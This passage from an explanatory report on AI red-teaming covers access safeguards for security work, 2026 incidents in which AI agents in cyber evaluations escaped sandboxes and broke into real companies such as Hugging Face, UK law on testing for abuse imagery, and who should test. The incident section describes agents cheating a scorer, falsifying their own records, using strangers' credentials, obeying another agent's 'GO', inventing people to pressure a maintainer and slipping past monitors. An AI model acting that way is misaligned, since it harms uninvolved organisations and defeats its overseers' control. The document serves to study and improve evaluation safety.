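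The process can seem excessive even for defensive work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a developer asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in their own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work after the developer agreed to the change. The developer objected to handing over an ID, letting Anthropic keep the data and waiting several days for a decision that might be a refusal. The complaint about waiting has since weakened. In October Anthropic aimed to decide within seven business days, and by December its target for the defensive tier was two days, although offensive applications took more than two weeks.

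Storing data is harder to justify to people who handle undisclosed flaws, since a leak could help criminals before a fix exists. Antipov reports that Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said the company preferred local models for finding and exploiting flaws, to keep the material on its own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that would not help individuals.

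Researchers abroad face a less predictable obstacle. Anthropic said in October that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody will divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since Anthropic attributed an earlier campaign to a state and an honest researcher may have no power to refuse a government that demands the account. But Anthropic did not list the countries it had in mind, so applicants cannot tell whether better evidence would help. Because the US government is involved in the highest tier, foreign applicants to that tier also depend partly on a government that is not their own. Anthropic says it is working with that government to admit more organisations, including some outside the United States.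 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced plans to expand verification, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which may protect users everywhere but does not give rejected researchers a tool.

Some critics would drop most of these barriers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that closed models should be widely available for security work, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on monitored services when open models are only a few months behind. Lawfare argued more narrowly that open models could not yet run whole campaigns on request but already helped experts work faster. Scale's results also suggest that an attacker who is refused can find help elsewhere. But the attackers in both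 campaigns chose Claude despite the monitoring, and in Mexico they used it for weeks. Access for everyone would therefore require much faster detection than Anthropic managed there.

A narrower change, checking that applicants control the system they want to test, would help developers like techtipsy, who wanted to test a product they ran. An ID shows a developer's name but not that they run the product. Anthropic already uses a similar check when it has some applicants run a command to prove that they administer a cloud account. Proof of control is closer to authorisation than a verified name is, but hired testers and bounty hunters would still need confirmation from the owner.

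## The 2026 evaluations that broke into real companies

Proof that a tester controls the target helps only if the test stays on that target. In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents in their own cybersecurity tests had attacked outside systems whose owners knew nothing of the tests. The testers' permission to test the models was real, since they owned them or had the developers' agreement. They had also chosen practice targets, but they could not authorise the agents' attacks on other people's systems.

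### The limits OpenAI set

The most serious intrusion resulted from a test using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability.

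Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and let them install software only through an internal package service. Each agent had to work alone and was instructed to use only the flaw named in the task.

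The agents broke all of these limits, with the help of previously unknown flaws in the package service. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | In training runs, left notes for one another in the package service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around late May |
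| 26–27 June | In an ExploitGym run, took administrator control of the package service | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | OpenAI did not detect the activity |
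| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, then broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI system; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents; it linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day |

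On 17 July, OpenAI was therefore asking Hugging Face about damage that OpenAI's own agents had done, without knowing they were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers this under a separate heading.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials and some internal data, and made copies of private test material public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew the source, describes many thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

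In a statement updated through July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. The models used two of the four accounts as a relay and a place to store data, and only read from the other two.

OpenAI's agents had also changed something on another company's platform before July. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a web relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but the episode shows that agents would already use strangers' accounts to finish a task.

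### Why 700 agents joined in

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

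The trouble started with unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the task names. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within about four hours they had a method for producing the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flag, because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on *how* an agent obtained it. To fool that check, they tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. They went into Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym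 runs that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

In July OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had taken test answers from Hugging Face. METR concluded that the models' attacks were aimed more at learning about the scorer than at stealing answers. METR based this on the transcripts, and OpenAI's August account also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the right flag.

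Whichever motive came first, no person at OpenAI had intended the attack, and the agents were not after money or secrets for their own sake. Hugging Face still lost the same data and had to make the same repairs as it would have after a criminal break-in.

The transcripts also show that the agents handled permission poorly. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One paused before running code there because it had no authorisation to harm a real system. A second agent, in another sandbox, then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, noting that "GO authorization" had arrived. The second agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust such unauthorised instructions.

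A few agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

METR's inquiry had narrow terms. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had responded or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There was so much text that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of it. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

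METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting. Its counts of agents and messages are reliable because they come from records it examined directly. Its account of motives is somewhat less certain, and it did not address who at OpenAI should have stopped the tests because OpenAI had not asked it to.

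### The warnings before July

According to OpenAI's report, a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access around late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, and the on-call staff let the run continue. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not recognise the board's significance. If so, the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not know the essential facts that others in the company already knew.

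Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to a summary published with the article in The Straits Times, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

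The emails concerned monitoring in general and did not predict an attack on Hugging Face, but monitoring was one of the main things that failed. OpenAI had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct and had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

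OpenAI had a sound reason for switching off refusals, because they would have spoiled the measurement. The same reason would not justify leaving out a monitor that only watches. A company can measure an agent's full ability to attack software and still have someone ready to stop it if it attacks the wrong software.

### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

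All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic names the partner for the first three as Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Claude again had to capture a flag, this time from a fictional organisation on a simulated network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up and neither noticed.

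Claude therefore had no sandbox wall to break through. Different versions of it behaved differently once they were outside:

- Claude Opus 4.7 went after a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and took credentials and user data. It also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
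- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it had been unable to abort its task.

None of the organisations in the first three cases had contacted Anthropic. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of them. Neither had detected the activity, and both learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic, the company responsible, told them.

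Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that its environment was simulated. It has since partly withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took harmful actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to reckless pursuit of the task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued attacking in most of the reruns.

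The original explanation still has some merit. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack, as a human penetration tester's rules of engagement would have. Claude was told to find the flag and was also told, falsely, "You have no internet access." That sentence only described the environment, so it didn't tell Claude what it was allowed to do if it did have access.

Accounts differ on Irregular's share of the blame. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, attributes the open connections to Irregular's misconfigurations. Anthropic accepts that both companies should have checked the connections and read the logs, and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. That seems right, because Anthropic had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards and could have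 demanded proof that the environment was sealed.

According to Claims Journal, a test environment also inadvertently gave models from Meta access to real systems.

### A British test with the internet switched on

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, both to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also disabled the developers' cyber filters with the developers' agreement.

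AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour.

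AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because someone was alert. It had not told the agents to leave third parties alone because it thought models trained to behave well would not need the instruction. Errors in some prompts also led agents to conclude that the task was impossible within its limits, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

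AISI made the most deliberate choice of these testers and caught the problem fastest, but it had still exposed members of the public to an experiment without asking them. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### Should a test environment be online?

Security firms have isolated their sandboxes for decades to keep dangerous software from damaging anything outside. Some now want to loosen that rule for AI. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure a model's abilities. Real attackers use the internet to look up flaws, fetch tools and find careless people. A model that seems harmless offline may be dangerous with internet access, and a developer that has tested it only offline would then choose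 the wrong safeguards.

This is a serious argument, but Irregular would benefit if the industry came to see connected tests as normal, because its own errors left real systems open to Claude. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned in the same report that there may be victims nobody knows about. Anthropic's experience supports his warning, since its incidents went back to January and it found them only when it searched for them.

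A realistic test needs targets that behave like real ones, but testers don't have to use systems whose owners have refused or were never asked. They can copy websites, build imitation companies and supply the tools an agent needs from a fixed store. The copies will never be perfect. Some questions, such as whether a model can deceive a stranger, are hard to study without strangers, but tests of those questions also most need the consent of the people involved.

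More convincing simulations also make it easier for a model to treat a real company as part of the exercise if containment fails. Anthropic points out that security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not evidence that a model has left the exercise. Sealing the sandbox does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's agents escaped one that had no direct outside connection. Evaluators have to assume that agents might reach an outside party, and they need a way to stop the agents if that happens.

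### The new rules for cyber tests

All three organisations have moved towards keeping tests offline unless there is a good reason to connect them. The table lists the main changes each announced in August.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, directly or through other systems, apart from a restricted service for specific needs | None by default, in its own tests and its partners' | Only where staff can justify it, with finer control over what agents can reach |
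| Monitoring | Software reads the reasoning and actions of its more capable models in every test that uses tools | Software blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person | Software watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions |
| Tasks without a solution | Training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Evaluators should confirm beforehand that a solution exists | Extra checks that the intended solution works |

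OpenAI has also tried to fix the slow response. When its monitors raise their most severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which would have mattered on 27 June. It shut down ExploitGym and, as of late August, had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

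Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) goes furthest on scope. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and asked every organisation that runs those models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices before testing resumed. Each prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. Evaluators should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

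Monitoring is less reliable than the table might suggest. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they classified the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated as true. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on reading models' written reasoning, so it may have the same weakness.

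The two companies have also arranged different kinds of outside scrutiny. METR had six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

### Who answers for the damage

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

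OpenAI's technical report contains evidence for both sides of that argument. OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that led one another astray. The attack also depended on flaws that the software's makers had not known about. But by the time OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, agents had already escaped through the same service, and staff had traced some of that activity to the same evaluation. Another escape attempt was much easier to predict than an attack on Hugging Face in particular, which may have been impossible to foresee.

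The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes an earlier round of questions about how the two companies contain and test their models. It also reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not apply to such tests because of its research exemption.

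That argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal model, which the company used only for research and never intended to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market when its agents joined the attack. It also requires counting what happened on Hugging Face's servers as research, although nobody there had agreed to take part. If the lawyers are nevertheless right, the AI Act would require companies to test their most capable models adversarially but would barely address the harm those tests do to outsiders before a model's release. Hugging Face and the others would have to rely on ordinary hacking and negligence laws, which courts have rarely had to apply to a break-in that no person ordered.

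## Testing that is a crime without a permit: the UK law on child abuse imagery

In the United Kingdom, making or possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even when an AI model generated it, and the law firm CMS (2025) describes the offence as applying "regardless of intent". A tester who checks whether an image generator can produce such images could therefore commit this crime. The developer's permission does not prevent this, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. Nor does a sealed sandbox, which only keeps the test away from other people's systems.

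The tester cannot know beforehand whether a test will break the law, because that depends on whether the model refuses the request. If it complies, the tester has found a serious flaw but has also made an illegal image. Keeping the image as evidence risks a possession charge, and sending it to the engineers who must fix the model risks a distribution charge. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, warned that testers could commit an offence even by creating an image inadvertently (IWF (2025)).

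The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material. The government's press release of the same day was less careful, saying developers could not carry out safety testing at all. Developers can lawfully run some tests, but not the most direct one.

### What ministers may permit

The government responded with amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, announced on 12 November 2025. The bill already included a narrower power to authorise tests of tools for generating child abuse images. The amendments replaced it with one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the power is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

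Ministers first make regulations that create a defence to the relevant offences, and then authorise particular people to rely on it. An authorised tester may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool, such as a program found on an offender's computer, to produce illegal material. The tester may also check whether a tool, such as an ordinary image generator awaiting release, could be used to produce it.

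The regulations can also protect testers from laws other than those on abuse images. The list of offences includes sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing a manual on child abuse, so the defence could cover tests of chatbots too. The list omits two pornography offences that the same Act creates, one on images of sex between relatives and one on images of people who are, or pretend to be, under 16. Ministers can add to the list by regulation.

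The Act does not specify who may become a tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. According to the memorandum, the two ministers may also authorise staff of the Home Office or another department. An independent academic could in principle qualify, but all of the government's examples are organisations.

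Under the Act, the regulations may allow ministers to:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, either in the regulations or case by case;
- change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation;
- enforce the conditions, if necessary through new criminal offences punishable with a fine;
- charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.

Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they don't vote on individual testers. The UK government defends this on the grounds that choosing testers is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and that the right people may change over time. Speed is a fair reason to keep Parliament out of each decision, but it doesn't explain why the Act contains no duty to publish the names of authorised testers. Publishing them would let outsiders see whether ministers had favoured developers over their critics.

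### Whether anyone can use the defence yet

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers a power to act, so a developer that began testing that day would have had no more protection than before.

| Measure | Effect | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing offences | Forbid making, possessing or distributing abuse images, including AI-generated ones | In force |
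| Sections 111 and 112 | Let ministers create a defence for authorised testers | In force |
| Regulations under section 111 | Would create the defence and set the terms | Unconfirmed |
| Sections 72 to 74 | Forbid making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate abuse images | Not in force |

It is unclear whether ministers have made the regulations or authorised anyone. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet from May, still described the defence as a delegated power and named no tester. Developers and charities will not be able to test models as the announcement promised until ministers have done both.

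The new offence in sections 72 to 74 makes the regulations more urgent. Offenders take ordinary models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The offence extends the law from the images to the adapted models themselves, and once it is in force, possessing such a model will carry up to five years in prison. The UK government says the offence is aimed at these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers.

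However, the wording seems to cover a charity that keeps such a model in order to study it. The Act provides a defence for the intelligence agencies, for people working for the communications regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity might well succeed with the last defence, but it would have to prove its purpose after being charged. Authorisation under section 111 is meant to settle the matter in advance, so ministers would do well to have the regulations ready before they bring the new offence into force.

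### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The IWF supported the amendment with figures comparing January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 to 426, but the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Each report is a web page that may contain one image or hundreds. The rise in reports appears in the headline of the press release, and the fall in images and videos appears in a note at the end.

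The severity of the material is a better argument for acting. Items in Category A, the most serious legal class, rose from 2,621 to 3,086 and made up 56% of the total, up from 41% a year earlier. Images of children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92. The IWF identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026). It found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF (2026)).

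These numbers partly depend on where the charity's analysts looked. But a rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000 is too large to attribute to better searching alone, especially as video generators improved greatly over the same period.

The figures give less information about how much testing would help, because they do not show which models produced the images. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that many come from open-source models trained partly on images of real abuse. An offender who already has a copy of such a model can keep using it, whatever a tester later finds. Testing could do more to stop the next popular model from being released with the same weakness, and to protect the much larger number of people whose photographs someone might feed into a mainstream product.

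### Should developers have to test?

The Act allows developers to apply to test but does not require them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that campaigners objected to this as soon as the government announced the amendment, and wanted testing to be mandatory. The IWF welcomed the permission but wrote that allowing risk assessments and tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants an AI bill requiring developers to test every system before release to ensure that nobody can adapt it to make abuse images.

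The IWF cites a Savanta poll of 2,204 British adults in March 2026, in which more than four in five wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design. This shows strong support for regulation in general, but respondents may not have considered who should generate illegal images to test those systems.

Ministers have avoided committing to mandatory tests. Asked about the effect of making tests a legal requirement, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the bill and said that "no option is off the table" (written answer, 2 February 2026).

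The campaigners are right that the main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that careless developers are the least likely to apply. But a duty to test every model by trying to generate illegal images would also have drawbacks. Each successful test creates another illegal image that somebody has to secure and delete, and small developers might have to recruit people for work that the developers are badly equipped to supervise. Testing also cannot prove that a model can't be adapted to produce such images. A better rule would require every developer to assess the risk and have its safeguards checked, while leaving any generation of illegal images to a few authorised specialists.

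Those specialists would also need protection from the psychological harm that police officers and content moderators are known to suffer from viewing abuse images. A tester may see new images every day. The UK government promised to set up a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards to protect researchers' wellbeing, secure sensitive data and prevent leaks. The Act does not mention wellbeing. Ministers could make counselling, limits on viewing time or blurred images a condition of authorisation, but section 111 does not require them to.

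Software could spare people much of the exposure by sending the prompts, classifying the results and deleting them unseen. A person would still have to check the difficult cases. Developers also struggle to build good classifiers for this material because the law restricts who may hold the training examples.

### The position in the United States

American testers face a similar risk but have no permit scheme to apply to. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wrote in The New York Times in January 2026 that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" or properly distinguish them from malicious users. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. Her article followed a scandal over sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot of Elon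 Musk's company xAI, had made of people without their consent.

American law is less strict than British law about images of children who do not exist. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the right to free speech protects some computer-generated images made without a real child, while the British offence covers anything that appears to be an indecent photograph of a child. The American exception gives testers limited protection, because they cannot be sure that a model will invent a face instead of reproducing a real child's, and an obscene image may be illegal even if the child is invented.

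Stanford researchers recommended that Congress create a safe harbour so that technology companies could test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Two Senate bills deal with related problems but would not provide that protection:

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act concerns the screening of training data for abuse images. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that it would give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. A company could use that protection when it cleaned its data, but not when it tested what the finished model could produce.
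- The ENFORCE Act would apply the same penalties to AI-generated abuse material as to other kinds. It passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025, as Senator Cornyn's office's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025) announced. Heavier penalties may deter offenders, but they also give a cautious company another reason not to test.

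The British permit requires approval in advance, whereas the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI research in general would protect anyone who behaved responsibly. Advance approval is easier to justify here because some people who want these images would claim to be researchers, and a court could not undo the harm to a child whose likeness they had used. But it also lets ministers choose who may examine the models. A British authorisation would offer no defence in an American court, and many of the leading developers are American. A company might therefore need to keep the whole test, including the servers that store the images, inside the UK.

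### Testing without making the images

Testers without a permit must look for evidence that is not itself an illegal image. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, advises them to imitate real offenders' behaviour while staying within the law, and to have protocols for reporting what they find.

One approach is to test the safeguards with the image generator disconnected. OpenAI's automated check of how DALL-E 3 handled bad prompts came close to this. The same check on a request for abuse images could show whether the system failed to refuse, without producing an image, but not what the generator would have produced or whether a later filter would have blocked it.

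Testers can also use lawful substitutes. If a product is supposed to block all sexual images, they can test that rule by requesting images of fictional adults. A failure would suggest that the product's other protections need attention, but a pass would be weaker evidence that they work, because a filter may recognise one kind of image better than another.

A third method is to examine the training data. The IWF maintains a list of more than three million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of confirmed abuse images. A developer can automatically compare its data with the list and remove any matches without staff having to look at the pictures. The comparison finds only images that somebody has already identified, and a model trained on clean data might still combine harmless things it has learned into something illegal.

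British law limits even tests that involve only text. It is an offence to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", and a chatbot's answer could be such an item. A tester who gets this advice from a chatbot may therefore be unable to save the answer lawfully, although the developer would need to see it to understand what went wrong.

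## Which staff should do the testing: security teams, developers or everyone

The British law lets ministers choose who may run one especially dangerous kind of test. For most other tests, an organisation that has permission must choose among its own staff. People have argued for using security teams, the developers who built the system, experts in its subject, or the whole workforce.

People debating who should "own" testing often conflate three powers: running a test, deciding what it covers, and delaying a release because of the results. An organisation can give these powers to different people. For example, a company could invite every employee to look for flaws but let the product's manager decide what counts as a flaw and whether to fix it before launch.

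### The case for the security team

Givre argues in *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming* that security teams should be responsible for testing, which organisations often leave to the AI team because it built the system. Developers measure success by how well a system works, and in testing they tend to ask only whether it will produce harmful content. Security staff ask what an attacker could make it do, such as leak the documents it searches or obey an instruction hidden in one of them. Givre points out that nobody asks programmers to check their own code for this kind of weakness either, because they have much of the skill but the wrong incentives.

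Security staff would need to learn how a system assembles the text that a model reads, how it retrieves documents, and what its tools allow it to do. They would also have to get used to software that may answer the same question differently each time, and to treating an attack that works four times in ten as a finding. Givre says that none of this requires a background in machine learning, but his firm sells the training, so he has a reason to suggest that a course is enough.

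NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

Years of breaking into networks prepare security staff poorly for noticing harms that involve no attacker, such as biased advice. A security team is also only partly independent, because although it doesn't answer to the developers, both answer to executives who want the product released.

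### Developers and subject experts

Developers can test every day, unlike a team that arrives shortly before launch. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testing. One was an engineer on an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, whose team divided up simulated attacks each day and then worked out where and how to make repairs. Frequent testing is valuable because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, a system's performance usually declines as conditions move away from those its developers assumed.

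Knowing a system well also has a drawback, since testers who do tend to look where its builders would look. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model concentrate on bugs related to the training and fall into the defenders' "trap". Developers should keep testing, but other people should therefore test too.

Experts in a product's subject can catch confident, plausible errors that an attack specialist would miss. PowerToFly's *AI red teaming* gives the example of a financial model that withstands every standard attack but understates risk when a customer writes in Portuguese. The example appears to be invented, and PowerToFly sells expert testing. *AI red teaming* also cites research on clinical AI in which one model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 85% to 55% when the same cases were written in a regional dialect of English. The researchers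 found this drop by comparing scores across dialects, which doesn't require a doctor to read each answer, but thinking to test dialect at all was harder.

Experts can also misjudge how people will use a product. An engineer on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped to guide its training. The psychologists knew patients well, but not how patients would respond to a chatbot. Their questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the engineer's team had to shorten the questionnaires.

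### Opening the test to all staff

Salesforce, a business software company, has tried a broader approach. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes an internal bug bounty for Agentforce for Developers, a tool that helps programmers write code. Employees reported flaws, and the company paid a cash prize for the report that scored highest on a rubric covering bias, safety and privacy. Some employees explored how the tool might write code that used a customer's gender to predict purchases. A programmer could put that code into use without noticing the problem.

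Salesforce's Responsible AI team then wrote prompts to cover risks that the employees had missed. It worked with the product and research teams to narrow the criteria to issues such as toxic language, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups. New guardrails cut problematic answers to adversarial prompts by 90%. That figure is hard to interpret because Cha and colleagues do not give the number of prompts or say whether the guardrails' designers had already seen them. The improvement also probably came more from the specialists' follow-up than from the contest.

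A security engineer won the prize, which slightly supports Givre's position. But the argument for wide participation is that a more varied group notices more kinds of harm, and that doesn't depend on the average employee being good at attacks. Salesforce also encourages staff to report problems whenever they try out a product, and it hired an outside vendor to look for what insiders had missed.

A company's staff are still a poor substitute for the public. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recall that social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. All four work at Microsoft Research, but they draw on the history of content moderation, not on inside knowledge of Microsoft.

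NIST's profile sorts testers by what they bring to the work instead of by department:

| Testers | Who they are | When they help |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Likely users, who need no technical training | In large groups |
| Experts | Specialists in a subject such as medicine or cybersecurity | When a test needs knowledge of the subject or setting |
| Combination | Both, for example with experts checking prompts that the public wrote | When specialists are hard to recruit |
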